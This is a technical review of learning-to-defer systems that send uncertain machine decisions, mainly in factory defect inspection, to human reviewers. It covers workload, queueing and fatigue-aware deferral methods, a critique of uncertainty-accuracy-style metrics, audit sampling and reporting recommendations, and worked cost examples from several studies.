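Without a limit on workload, these rules would send every case to the best inspector. With a limit, that inspector should get the cases where they most outperform the others, which may not be the cases they are best at. Suppose Anna and Ben can each check one more part. On the first part, a review by Anna would save $100 and one by Ben $90. On the second, Anna would save $60 and Ben $10. Giving Anna the first part and Ben the second saves $110 in total, while the reverse saves $150.

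*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) solves this assignment problem for teams that review alerts about possible fraud. One model estimates the probability of fraud. A second takes the case and an analyst's identity and estimates how likely that analyst is to be right. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimise the total expected cost without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Only this last step uses the limits, so a manager can change them when someone is off sick without retraining either model.

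The second model covers the whole team at once and needs only one analyst's decision per past case. Earlier methods for teams needed every analyst's decision on every case, which few workplaces collect. In tests with different teams of nine simulated analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. The researchers generated the simulated analysts' errors from each case's features, so real analysts' errors may be harder to predict from those features.

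Alves and colleagues also object to Mozannar and Sontag's method of training the classifier and the deferral rule together. A classifier trained that way can learn too little about the cases it would defer, and it will do badly on them when no reviewer is available. But joint training makes better use of scarce data. With 2,000 training images and a simulated reviewer who knew five of the ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag's system was 70.1% accurate, against 62.3% for separate training. A factory that often runs a night shift without inspectors should probably still choose separate training, despite its lower accuracy in that test.

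Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, show that when each person or model must take a fixed share of the work, the best policy gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy minus a "shadow price" on their time. The prices are not given at the start, so their system keeps a running count for each reviewer, which rises when the reviewer gets more than their target share of cases and falls when they get less. It subtracts half of this count from the reviewer's estimated accuracy, so an overloaded reviewer receives only the cases where their estimated accuracy is much higher than the others'.

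One of their tests paired a neural network with recorded answers from a person who had labelled noisy photographs. The system made fewer errors than it would have by assigning the same share of cases to the person at random. But random assignment is a weak baseline, and the method also assumes that the correct answer is available immediately after each decision.

### Reviews that wait in a queue

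A daily limit does not control when cases arrive during the day. With fixed cutoffs, reviewers build up a backlog in busy hours. In quiet hours, they sit idle while the software decides borderline cases alone.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem on social platforms. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. Their rule takes the smaller of the expected losses from keeping a post up and from taking it down, the same quantity a factory would use to rank its reviews, and multiplies it by how long people would go on viewing the post. The software sends the post to review if the result, times a fixed weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. A post therefore needs a higher score to be reviewed when the backlog of similar posts is longer.

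They prove that the average loss above their benchmark grows in proportion to a post's viewing time if either software or people do all the work, but only with the square root of that time under their rule. In simulations, the rule also beat policies that ignored the queue.

The queue also affects learning, because posts get labels only when they are reviewed, after waiting in the queue. If the software stops sending one kind of post to review, it no longer gets the labels needed to check its decisions on that kind. Lykouris and Weng therefore allow one post at a time to skip the queue solely because its label would be useful.

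Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, examine the same trap with language models that answer questions and can refer them to an expert. Their rule is to defer when the model's accuracy at its current confidence level is below

1 − (full cost of a deferral / cost of a wrong answer)

The full penalty for deferring a question includes the delay it causes for later ones. In the tests, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. A review has a 35% chance of finishing in each round. If waiting carried no penalty, the system would defer answers with less than a 75% chance of being right. The expected wait adds at least 0.056 to the penalty for deferring, so the cutoff is never above about 69%, and it falls as the queue grows.

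The software has to estimate the accuracy at each confidence level from completed reviews, and a run of luck can make that estimate too high. If answers at one level are right 60% of the time, there is a 13% chance that the first four reviewed are all correct. Software that then assumes 100% accuracy accepts every later answer at that level and never gets another label to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues instead use the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the reviews so far. Over 100,000 questions at these prices, a level with a perfect record may need as many as 39 reviews before the software starts accepting its answers.

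The software's confidence was based on how many of 20 generated answers agreed. On medical exam questions, the two small models in the main tests were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 agreed. A policy that treated agreement as the true accuracy had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning method. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy, that policy did about as well as the main learning method. The extra reviews therefore help mainly when the software's confidence is badly calibrated.

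Saketos and colleagues tested real model outputs but simulated the queue. Like Lykouris and Weng, they assume that experts are always right. That assumption affects the labels too. When the software would pass a defective part and the reviewer also misses the defect, the software's decision is recorded as correct. The software then looks more accurate than it is and sends fewer such parts to review.

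### Reviewers who tire

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let the reviewer's accuracy depend on how many cases they have already handled. Their system, FALCON, assumes that accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along the curve

base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₀)))

where n is the number of cases reviewed so far, n₀ marks the middle of the decline and k sets its steepness. With one of their example settings and a session of 100 cases, the reviewer is about 96% accurate after 20 reviews, 85% after 38 and 73% after 60.

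Each deferral tires the reviewer and makes later reviews less reliable, so the software can't judge each case separately. FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions when to defer, based on the image and the number of cases already reviewed. Penalties during training keep the review rate within a chosen range, such as 55% to 65%. FALCON can then decide an easy case itself early in the session so that the reviewer is fresher for a hard one later.

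Zhang and colleagues compared methods by their average accuracy across all review rates. FALCON scored 74.0 on everyday photographs, against 71.0 for the best of four other methods, and 84.1 against 83.2 on slides of colon tissue. Its advantage depends heavily on how fast reviewers tire. When the methods had trained on the reviewer's fatigue pattern, FALCON led by 5.0 points with a reviewer who tired rapidly and by 0.8 with one who stayed above 80% accuracy. A factory that rotates its inspectors every half hour may therefore gain very little.

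All these reviewers were simulated. One simulation used a curve from Cowley and Gale's 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again performed best, but the images were colon slides and the errors were random. If a factory inspector's detection rate fell by the same amount, with wrong rejections still at 5%, the deferral band would shrink from 0.004–0.071 to 0.005–0.047. So as the shift goes on, the software should pass slightly more parts and reject many more without review.

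FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that reviewers don't recover within a session. Both assumptions are doubtful for a system that handles the easy cases itself and sends the hard ones to reviewers.

### Reviewers whose skill changes

A reviewer's skill doesn't always follow a set curve. It may recover after lunch or improve with practice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a system that does not require assumptions about how that skill will change. A recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, receives each new image along with whether the reviewer got the last deferred case right.

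In the main test by Mou and colleagues, simulated reviewers followed the changing accuracy of three real people who had labelled photographs. The system was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than standard learning to defer. The researchers then replayed the 200 answers each person had given, and the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last is too small to distinguish from chance. This is better evidence than a simulation, because real people make more mistakes on hard images. But those people had labelled all 200 images without any software, and might have done better or worse if they had seen only the images the software deferred. None of the methods described here has yet been tested with a live reviewer.

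Most of the gain came from the usual pattern of good and bad periods, which the network had learned in training. Withholding the reviewer's recent results reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. This is encouraging for factories, which may learn of a missed defect only when a customer complains weeks later. Recent results mattered more when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern, adding as much as 0.58 points during a sudden drop in one person's accuracy.

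On chest X-rays, the system also did better than standard learning to defer when paired with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over the working week. Mou and colleagues took the pattern from a study of real trainees but exaggerated the changes to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to what a real hospital would see.

If the software classifies a reviewer as tired and stops deferring cases to them, it gets no data to show when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending that reviewer an occasional case. They also warn that a running record of each person's mistakes could be used to monitor workers, and they recommend using it only for deferral decisions and letting reviewers override the software.

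## How to score correct flagging decisions

A factory that tries two deferral systems on the same parts has to decide which one flags better. A common score, uncertainty accuracy, sorts the software's answers into four groups, by whether each answer was right and whether the software flagged it as uncertain. In the example with 10,000 parts and 500 reviews, the groups are:

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
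|---|---|---|
| Software's answer correct | 9,466 | 424 |
| Software's answer wrong | 34 | 76 |

Uncertainty accuracy is the share of cases that are either correct and unflagged or wrong and flagged:

(9,466 + 76) / 10,000 = 0.954

Without flags, the same classifier gets 9,890 answers right and 110 wrong, for a score of 0.989, so the flags lower the score. But if the reviewer makes no mistakes, the flags reduce misses from 20 to 4 and, at the earlier prices of $1,000 for a miss, $20 for a false alarm and $2 for a review, reduce the total cost from $21,800 to $5,600.

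### Why the score falls when the system improves

Flagging a wrong answer adds one case to the score's numerator, and flagging a correct answer removes one. Of the 500 flags, 76 added a case and 424 removed one. A needless review therefore lowers the score as much as an unflagged miss, although in this factory the review costs $2 and the miss costs $1,000.

Flagging a part raises the expected score only if the software's answer is more likely to be wrong than right. A calibrated defect/no-defect classifier that always gives the more likely answer never meets this condition, so it gets its best expected score by flagging nothing. A classifier that rejects every part above p = 0.02 gives many answers that are probably wrong, and flagging those would raise the expected score. But flagging a part that it passes at p = 0.01 would lower the expected score, even though that review saves $10.

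Chow's way of counting costs leads to the same result. Let every unflagged error cost 1 and every review cost r. If the software makes E errors in all, flagged or not, the total cost is

(1 − r) × unflagged errors + r × needless reviews + rE

The last term is the same whichever answers the software flags. The first two terms have equal weights when r is 1/2, so ranking flagging policies by uncertainty accuracy treats a review as half as bad as an error. Chow's review band shrinks to zero width at exactly that ratio.

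### Where the score came from

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) called this formula "classification quality" in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, before it had its current names. They proposed it for problems where nobody has worked out the costs, and wrote that a cost function is the ideal measure where one exists. They also pointed out that some comparisons don't require knowing the costs. For example, if two systems defer the same number of cases, the one that lets fewer errors through is better regardless of what errors and reviews cost.

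A related paper, *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015), treats a system with a classification quality of Q as equivalent, in correct decisions, to a classifier that never defers and has an accuracy of Q. By this measure, the factory's system with flags is equivalent to a classifier that makes 460 errors, although it makes only 34 errors on the parts that nobody checks.

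Mukhoti and Gal introduced the version for image patches, called PAvPU (patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation* (2018). Their software labelled every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They divided each image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and counted a patch as accurate if enough of its pixels were right, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty was above a cutoff. They assumed that an uncertain prediction "may or may not be accurate". Under that assumption, an accurate but uncertain patch is not a fault, but it still lowers PAvPU.

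They compared two uncertainty signals on one network, entropy and the disagreement between repeated runs. Entropy flagged 90% of the wrong patches and disagreement only 67%, but disagreement had the higher PAvPU, 0.827 against 0.786. The published figures imply that entropy flagged about 29% of all patches and disagreement about 20%, and that flagging none would have scored about 0.91, higher than either signal. Disagreement might still be the better choice if reviews are expensive, but PAvPU doesn't take the cost of reviews into account.

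Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, turned the score into a training objective. They added a penalty to the network's usual loss:

log(1 + (correct but uncertain + wrong but certain) / (correct and certain + wrong and uncertain))

The real counts jump as a case crosses the cutoff, so the penalty uses smooth approximations that a network can learn from. Krishnan and Tickoo wanted better uncertainty estimates, not a deferral policy, and they report better calibration than earlier methods on images unlike the training data. A factory could train a network this way and still set its review cutoffs from costs, but it shouldn't use the same score to set them.

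By the end of that year, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2020) were using the name "uncertainty accuracy" in *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection*. They applied the measure to chest X-rays and called the four-group table an uncertainty confusion matrix. They described a confident error as the worst outcome and a needless flag as a "fortunate" one, but uncertainty accuracy gives both the same weight. They also defined measures that treat the groups separately. Uncertainty sensitivity, the share of wrong answers that the software flags, is 76/110 or 69% in the factory example. Uncertainty precision, the share of flags that fall on wrong answers, is 76/500 or 15%.

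Factory researchers have adopted the combined score. Habibpour, Gharoun and colleagues (2021), in *An Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Defect Detection in Casting Products*, tested four ensembles on photographs of pump impellers and reported uncertainty accuracies of 97% to 99% at a single cutoff. They held back a quarter of their 1,300 images for testing, so at 99% the flagging decision was wrong for about three images. Those could be defective impellers passed with confidence or sound ones flagged unnecessarily. The paper doesn't report how many images were flagged or how many defects were missed, so a manufacturer can't tell which errors occurred.

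The problem persists in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues, 2025), which used uncertainty accuracy to compare five ways of setting up a network that estimates its uncertainty from repeated runs. The two main results tables contain 50 pairs of plain accuracy and uncertainty accuracy. The uncertainty accuracy is lower in 43 of them, so turning the flags off would have raised the score. In one test on artificial data, the network was right 92.5% of the time but had an uncertainty accuracy of 73.5%.

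### High scores by chance

When the software is usually right and seldom flags anything, most answers are correct and unflagged even if the flags are unrelated to its errors. Flagging 500 of the 10,000 parts at random would give an uncertainty accuracy of about 0.940, only 0.014 less than the good flags in the example.

Ma, Rai and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to PAvPU in *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* and propose a correction, PAvPU Surplus. It is twice the correlation between "correct" and "unflagged", multiplied by the standard deviation of "unflagged". Flagging nothing scores zero, and random flags score zero on average. The factory's 500 flags score about 0.135, so this measure at least ranks them above flagging nothing.

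In their tests on street scenes, patches on the border between two objects had the highest PAvPU of any category for both networks they examined in detail, 0.847 and 0.855. Yet the Surplus for those patches was slightly below zero, which means the flags gave no useful information about which patches were wrong.

Ma and colleagues also object that PAvPU can favour a model that does badly on rare classes. Networks tend to be more uncertain about pedestrians than about roads, so a single cutoff flags many pedestrian patches, and PAvPU then rises if the network misclassifies them. They recommend reporting a separate figure for each class. Inspection needs this too, because the 100 defective parts make up only 1% of any average over 10,000. Surplus also gives a missed defect no more weight than a false alarm, so it doesn't solve the cost problem.

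### Precision of the flags

Jin and colleagues scored their ensembles by "false negative precision", which is the share of parts that are really defective among those the software would pass but flags. This measure focuses on missed defects, the error that matters most.

In the factory example, the 500 flags include 60 wrongly rejected parts and perhaps some of the 80 correctly rejected defects. The remaining 360 to 440 flags are on parts the classifier would pass, and 16 of these parts are defective, for a precision of 3.6% to 4.4%. Only 0.2% of all the parts the classifier would pass are defective, so reviewing the flagged ones finds defects about 20 times as often as checking them at random would. At 3.6% precision, a review saves $36 on average and costs $2.

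Precision is easy to inflate. Software that correctly flags only one pass has a precision of 100% but leaves 19 misses unflagged. Jin and colleagues therefore also counted the missed anomalies that their software had not flagged. In the factory that number is 4, which is more informative than the precision.

### Curves over many cutoffs

Comparing systems at a single cutoff can make one look better than it is. Risk-coverage curves avoid this by showing the error rate among decided cases at every level of coverage, the share of cases the software decides. When the factory's software sends 500 of 10,000 parts to reviewers, its coverage is 95%. It gets 34 of the remaining 9,500 parts wrong, an error rate of 0.36%, compared with 1.1% at full coverage. The error rate among decided cases falls when the flags help.

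Some errors can count more than others. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines risk as an average loss, which can be measured in dollars. The factory's loss per decided part falls from $2.18 at full coverage to about $0.48 at 95% coverage, not counting the cost of reviews.

Researchers often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, where lower is better. This area depends heavily on the software's most confident answers. If only the most confident answer is wrong, the error rate is 100% when the software decides one case, 50% when it decides two, and so on. Over 10,000 cases, an error in the most confident answer adds about 14 times as much to the area as an error halfway down the confidence ranking, even though both would reach the customer at 95% coverage.

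*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the unflagged errors by all cases instead of by the decided ones. An error in first place then counts only twice as much as one halfway down. The area under this new curve has a simple formula:

(1 − A) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is the software's plain accuracy and A is the chance that it is less confident about a randomly chosen wrong answer than about a randomly chosen correct one. At 98.9% accuracy, random confidence scores (A = 0.5) give an area of 0.0055 and a good ranking (A = 0.9) gives 0.0011. A smaller area is better, but a more accurate classifier can have a smaller area despite a worse ranking, so accuracy should be reported alongside the area.

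Both areas also give as much weight to 30% coverage as to 95%. A factory with time to review only 500 of every 10,000 cases will never run at 30%, so the part of the curve within its review capacity is more useful than the total area.

### Utilities that count the wrong things

Where prices are known, total cost is the obvious score. Where they are uncertain, a factory can work out how far they would have to move to change the decision. The 500 reviews cost $1,000 and prevent 60 false alarms that would have cost $1,200, so flagging saves money even if a miss costs nothing. If false alarms cost nothing instead, flagging saves money as long as a miss costs more than $62.50.

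A utility can also leave out a cost altogether. For example, the formal objective of Muric and Minton counts only true positives, the defects caught. Under this objective, a system that rejects every part beats the system with 500 reviews, because it catches all 100 defects instead of 96. It needs no reviews, but it also scraps 9,900 sound parts at a cost of $198,000.

The upper cutoff doesn't affect this objective, because defective parts above the lower cutoff count as caught whether the software or a perfect reviewer rejects them. Muric and Minton noticed that the upper cutoff made little difference in their simulations and attributed this to the shape of the score distributions, but it follows from the formula. They never simulated an upper cutoff below 0.5, so they didn't encounter the reject-everything solution. In a footnote, they suggest counting all correct decisions or weighting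 each outcome by its cost, and either would be a better default. F1 also doesn't reward rejecting everything. It rises from 0.59 to 0.85 when the factory adds its 500 reviews, but is 0.02 if the factory rejects every part.

### Scoring the machine and the reviewer together

A risk-coverage curve leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. Error rates usually fall as the software decides fewer cases, so software that always abstains would look best on the curve. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024) instead add the software's errors on the cases it keeps to the doctors' errors on the cases it defers. They plot this joint error rate, and a joint F1, at each level of coverage.

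The researchers tested the method on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients in eight countries. The correct diagnoses came from tissue examination. About 14 doctors had assessed each case, so the researchers could look up a doctor's assessment of any case the software deferred. All the joint systems did better than either doctors or software alone. On images from ultrasound machines that the software had not seen in training, working jointly gave an F1 about 4% higher than either alone and took 75% less of the doctors' time.

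Past a certain point, deferring more cases made the results worse, because doctors started to replace correct answers with wrong ones. The best coverage on familiar equipment ranged from 60% for one type of network to 95% for another. The peak figures are probably somewhat optimistic, since the researchers picked the best point on each curve after seeing the results. They also warn that a cutoff chosen on one hospital's data may not suit another's. The doctors had made their assessments without knowing which cases the software would defer.

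The factory example shows how much a joint score can matter. The four-group table at the start doesn't show how many of the 424 correct answers sent to review were correct rejections. Suppose one version of the system sends none of its 80 correctly rejected defects to the reviewer, and another sends all 80. The table uses the earlier inspector, who misses 20% of defects and wrongly rejects 5% of sound parts.

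| | No correct rejections reviewed | All 80 correct rejections reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Defects sent to the reviewer | 16 | 96 |
| Uncertainty accuracy | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Error rate among decided parts | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Misses with a perfect reviewer | 4 | 4 |
| Misses with this inspector | about 7 | about 23 |
| Total cost with this inspector | about $9,300 | about $25,200 |

The second version costs more than using no reviewer. Uncertainty accuracy and the risk-coverage curve are the same for both versions, because both flag the same number of correct answers and the same number of wrong ones.

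### What "uncertain" does to an accuracy figure

Even plain accuracy becomes ambiguous when a system has a third answer. The factory's results support four different figures:

| How the calculation handles the 500 flagged parts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uses the software's best guess | 98.9% |
| Leaves them out | 99.6% |
| Counts them as errors | 94.7% |
| Counts them as correct, assuming a perfect reviewer | 99.7% |

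Leaving deferred parts out of the accuracy calculation is the most tempting choice and the easiest to abuse. A much worse classifier, with 1,000 errors in 10,000 parts, could defer 1,500 parts, including 900 it would have misclassified. Its accuracy on the remaining 8,500 would be 98.8%, almost the same as the better classifier's accuracy on all 10,000. Condessa and colleagues note that accuracy calculated this way can reach 100% even when a system also defers many cases it would have classified correctly.

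Accuracy on the decided cases can also be high when the software misses every defect among them. In the version of the factory where the software sends the reviewer all 80 defective parts it had correctly rejected, it decides only four defective parts itself. It passes all four, and its accuracy is still 99.6%.

A score can also partly remove uncertain cases by giving them less weight. *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Machine Learning Performance in binary Classification Tasks* (Sperling, Lämmer and colleagues, 2022) multiplies each case's contribution to both the top and the bottom of the accuracy fraction by e^(−ud), where u is the software's uncertainty and d sets how strong the discount is. Suppose software gets ten certain cases right and five of ten uncertain ones, for an accuracy of 75%. If u is 0 for the certain cases and 2 for the uncertain ones, and d is 1, each uncertain case counts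 as 0.135 of a case and the accuracy becomes 94%. The discounted figure may help someone studying the network, but it doesn't measure how often an inspection system is right.

### Finding the misses that nobody reviews

All these calculations use stored parts already known to be good or defective. On a working line, the factory doesn't know which of the passed parts are defective. It can't count them from the reviewed cases, because reviewers see only the parts the software flagged, and customer complaints reveal only some of the misses.

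The factory therefore has to take a random sample of the passed parts and inspect them carefully. Finding no defects does not prove that there are none. If a share p of passed parts is defective, the chance that n random parts are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest defect rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 300 passed parts finds no defects, it shows with 95% confidence only that the defect rate among passed parts is below about 1%. That doesn't help when 1% of all parts were defective before inspection. Finding no defects in 1,500 parts would lower the limit to 0.2%, which still allows about 19 missed defects among the roughly 9,400 passed parts. The example has only 4 missed defects, a rate of about 0.04%, and confirming a rate that low would require auditing about 7,000 parts and finding no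 defects.

One day's audit is therefore of little use on its own, but daily audits can be combined as long as the product, camera, software and cutoffs stay the same. Fifty parts a day make 1,500 in a month. If the audit finds one defect instead of none, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The sample has to be random. If inspectors pick the parts that look most suspicious, they will find more defects but won't be able to estimate how many remain. A factory can still audit a larger share of the parts near the cutoff if it weights the defects it finds to correct for this. If it audits one in ten of those parts and one in a hundred of the others, each defect near the cutoff counts as 10 and each defect elsewhere counts as 100. The 3/n limit doesn't apply directly to a sample drawn at different rates.

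The audit also needs a better test than the ordinary inspection, such as a laboratory measurement or a second inspector who doesn't know the first result. If the auditor overlooks 20% of defects, the limit after an audit that finds none is about 3.75/n. The audit should include parts that the reviewer passed, because they account for about 19 of the 23 misses in the more expensive version of the factory above.

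### The figures a report should give

Six counts describe what the software did. For the version of the factory in which no correct rejections go to review, they are:

| | Passed by software | Sent to reviewer | Rejected by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| Sound parts | 9,386 | 484 | 30 |

A report on any such system should give these six counts at the cutoffs it would really use, together with:

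- the reviewer's final decisions on the deferred cases, split into defective and sound, or a clear statement that the reviewer is assumed to be perfect
- the misses and false alarms of the same classifier without deferral
- the source of the correct answers and, for a working line, the size of the random audit, how the factory chose the parts and how many defects it found
- the time each review takes and the review rate in the busiest period, since an average of 5% may hide an hour at 20%

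A reader can use these counts to calculate the review rate, the share of defects missed and the total cost at their own prices, but can't recover the counts from uncertainty accuracy.

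## Tests on stored inspection data: what the flags catch and how many cases they send

Most tests of an "uncertain" output use stored cases with known answers. Researchers run the software, count the cases it would have sent to a reviewer and check how many of its errors are among them. This takes little work because nobody has to review the cases, but accurate software makes few errors to count.

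### Two errors in 270 images

The classifier in *RobustDefect-LLM* sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect and named the right type for 268 of 270 test images. The system sends an image to a reviewer if the classifier's highest probability is below 0.90, or if its top two probabilities are less than 0.10 apart. The first rule sent 237 images to review (88%), including both errors, and the second rule added none. The system classified the other 33 images correctly without review.

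| Highest probability | Images | Average confidence | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 51% | 2 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.90 or above | 33 | 93% | 0 |

A threshold of 0.60 would have caught both errors with 14 reviews instead of 237. The classifier is badly underconfident, since a calibrated one would have made about 45 errors on the 223 images in the middle row.

Two errors are too few to justify choosing 0.60. A threshold that catches only 22% of errors in the long run has a 5% chance of catching both of the first two. The next error might have a confidence of 0.7, and the 0.60 threshold would let it through. The developers also chose 0.60 only when they analysed the results, so nobody has tested it on new images.

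The evidence for the 0.90 threshold is no better. Reviewing 237 images picked at random would have caught both errors 77% of the time. By the 3/n rule, 33 correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%, but the classifier gets less than 1% wrong with no review at all. The test does support ranking images by confidence. Fourteen images picked at random would include both errors only about once in 400 tries, so low confidence probably does indicate errors in this classifier.

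At this error rate, collecting 30 errors would take about 4,000 images. The developers also blurred the test images, changed their brightness and added noise, which produced errors faster. Accuracy fell to 88% with mild damage (about 33 errors) and 34% with the worst (about 179). They didn't report how many of these errors the 0.90 threshold would have caught. It may not have caught most of them, since confidence barely changed in Ferdous's food photographs as accuracy collapsed in low light.

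Both errors confused one type of defect with another, and neither was a miss. In one, the classifier mistook a scratch for an inclusion (foreign material in the steel), and the system's rules would have sent that part for rework instead of accepting it. In the other, it mistook an inclusion for pitting, and both of those lead to rework. Because every image in the collection shows a defect, the test can't measure how often the system would pass a defective surface as sound.

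### Steel sheets with and without defects

*Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025) describes a test on images of steel sheets, including sheets without defects. Two networks, trained mostly on different images, examine each sheet. Each network runs several times with random parts switched off, and the variation in its answers measures its uncertainty. A sheet goes to a person if the networks disagree or if either one's uncertainty is above the normal range for its correct answers.

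In the first round, the two networks were right on 88% and 85% of the test images, and the rules flagged 1,665 of them. The published percentages imply about 7,000 test images, so the review rate was roughly 24%. About 34% of the flagged images had unusual lighting, compared with 2.4% of the rest. The developers retrained the networks with altered images, which raised their accuracy to about 97% and 98%. They also added brightness limits, so a person checks any image too dark or too bright for its predicted class.

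The final system classified about 96% of the images correctly and made roughly 280 errors. The flags caught all but six of them. Four of the six were sound sheets that the software marked as defective, and two were defective sheets that it passed. Fewer than 0.1% of the images were both misclassified and unflagged.

That is a very good catch rate, but the article doesn't give the final system's review rate. The review rate must be at least about 4%, since the flags caught some 270 errors, and it could be many times higher. The developers had also used the same test images to find where the networks failed, so the final system would probably do worse on new images.

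The two misses include only defects that never reached a reviewer. If 100 of the 270 flagged errors were defects that the networks would have passed, an inspector who overlooks 20% of defects would miss 20 of them, ten times as many as the software missed without a flag.

### Abstention on medical-device data

Butt and colleagues tested their learned "uncertain" output on two larger collections, neither of which contains images. One is simulated data from soldering circuit boards. The software uses six measurements, such as humidity and solder paste thickness, to distinguish sound boards from those with an open circuit or a bridge of excess solder. When it abstained on about 9% of cases, it was right on 98.2% of the rest. An ordinary classifier that answered every case was right on 95.1%.

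In 10,000 cases, the ordinary classifier would make 490 errors and the abstaining one about 170. If the reviewer is always right, reviewing the 900 abstentions removes about 320 errors, or about one for every three reviews.

When Butt and colleagues made the simulated defects harder to tell apart, abstention cut the error rate by only 19%, compared with 63% on the easier data. The flags were hardly worse, since about a third of the abstentions still removed an error. But the harder data produced about 1,240 errors in 10,000 cases, so 1,000 reviews couldn't catch them all even if every flagged case were an error.

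The other collection contains 266,170 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about problems with medical devices. The software classifies the outcome in each report as a malfunction, an injury, a serious injury or a death. On about 53,000 test reports, deferring 10% to reviewers raised accuracy from 94.7% to 97.2%. Those 5,300 reviews removed about 1,500 errors, or one for every three or four reviews, and left about 1,300. Deferring 30% made accuracy nearly perfect, but removing nearly all of the remaining errors took another 10,600 reviews, or about eight per error.

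Only 1,801 of the reports (0.7%) concern deaths, so overall accuracy shows very little about the most serious cases. The reports also describe devices already in use, so only the simulated collection resembles inspection on a production line.

### A review rate set by labour cost

*ALARM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that looks for abnormal events in home-security videos, such as a small child outdoors alone. Five general-purpose vision-language models describe each video, reason about it and give a first answer. They then read rules written by experts and may revise their answers. The uncertainty score combines three signals: how much the descriptions differ, how much the reasoning differs and how likely the models are to change their first answer. The system defers the videos with the highest scores, and the models decide the rest by majority vote.

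In a test on 1,203 videos, the system deferred 5% and was right on 84.3% of the rest. When the researchers dropped 5% at random instead, it was right on 81.6%. The difference implies that the system had been wrong on about 42 of the 60 deferred videos, compared with about 11 in a random 60. About 180 of the roughly 220 errors remained because only 60 videos went to review.

The system also sorted 432 photographs of wounds into seven types. Its accuracy on the remaining images was 91.7% when it deferred the 22 it flagged and 88.5% when the same number were dropped at random, which implies about 16 errors among the flagged images. The same reasoning steps without any deferral scored 79.7%, but dropping 5% of images at random can't raise accuracy from 79.7% to 88.5%. Probably the 79.7% is an average over the five models, while the other two figures come from their votes. Comparing 79.7% with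 91.7% therefore makes the gain from the flags look like 12 points when it was about 3.

ALARM can also choose its own review rate. It picks the rate P that gives the lowest value of

λP + (accuracy with the best single signal − accuracy with the combined score)

where λ is the price of human labour. On the wound photographs, the chosen rate was about 30% when λ was 0.07 or less. It fell to 15% at about 0.08, and to 5% when labour cost slightly more. The direction makes sense, although 5% was also the lowest rate in the published tests, so the last step may only show where the range ended.

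The second term is a poor guide to how many cases to review, because it measures how much the system gains from combining its three signals and ignores the harm done by errors, such as a missed fall or break-in. Suppose that at a review rate of 10% the combined score gives 90% accuracy on the unreviewed cases and the best single signal gives 88%, while at 20% both give 95%. Even if labour were free, the formula would rate 10% higher, although that leaves 9 errors in every 100 cases instead of 4. Chow's rule does account for the harm of a miss, and a company could apply it to the same test results if it first turned the uncertainty scores into calibrated probabilities.

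### Errors found per hundred reviews

The studies report their results in different ways, but most give enough figures to work out how often a flagged case was an error. The table assumes that a reviewer corrects every flagged error. The counts for the medical-device data and for ALARM are estimates from published accuracies.

| Test | Review rate | Errors caught | Errors left | Errors per 100 reviews | Errors per 100 random cases |
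|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel surfaces, threshold 0.90 | 88% | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Steel surfaces, threshold 0.60 | 5% | 2 | 0 | 14 | 0.7 |
| Steel sheets, final system | not given | about 270 | 6 | unknown | about 4 |
| Simulated soldering, per 10,000 cases | 9% | about 320 | about 170 | 36 | 5 |
| Device reports | 10% | about 1,500 | about 1,300 | 28 | 5 |
| Home videos | 5% | about 42 | about 180 | 70 | 18 |
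| Wound photographs | 5% | about 16 | about 34 | 72 | 11 |

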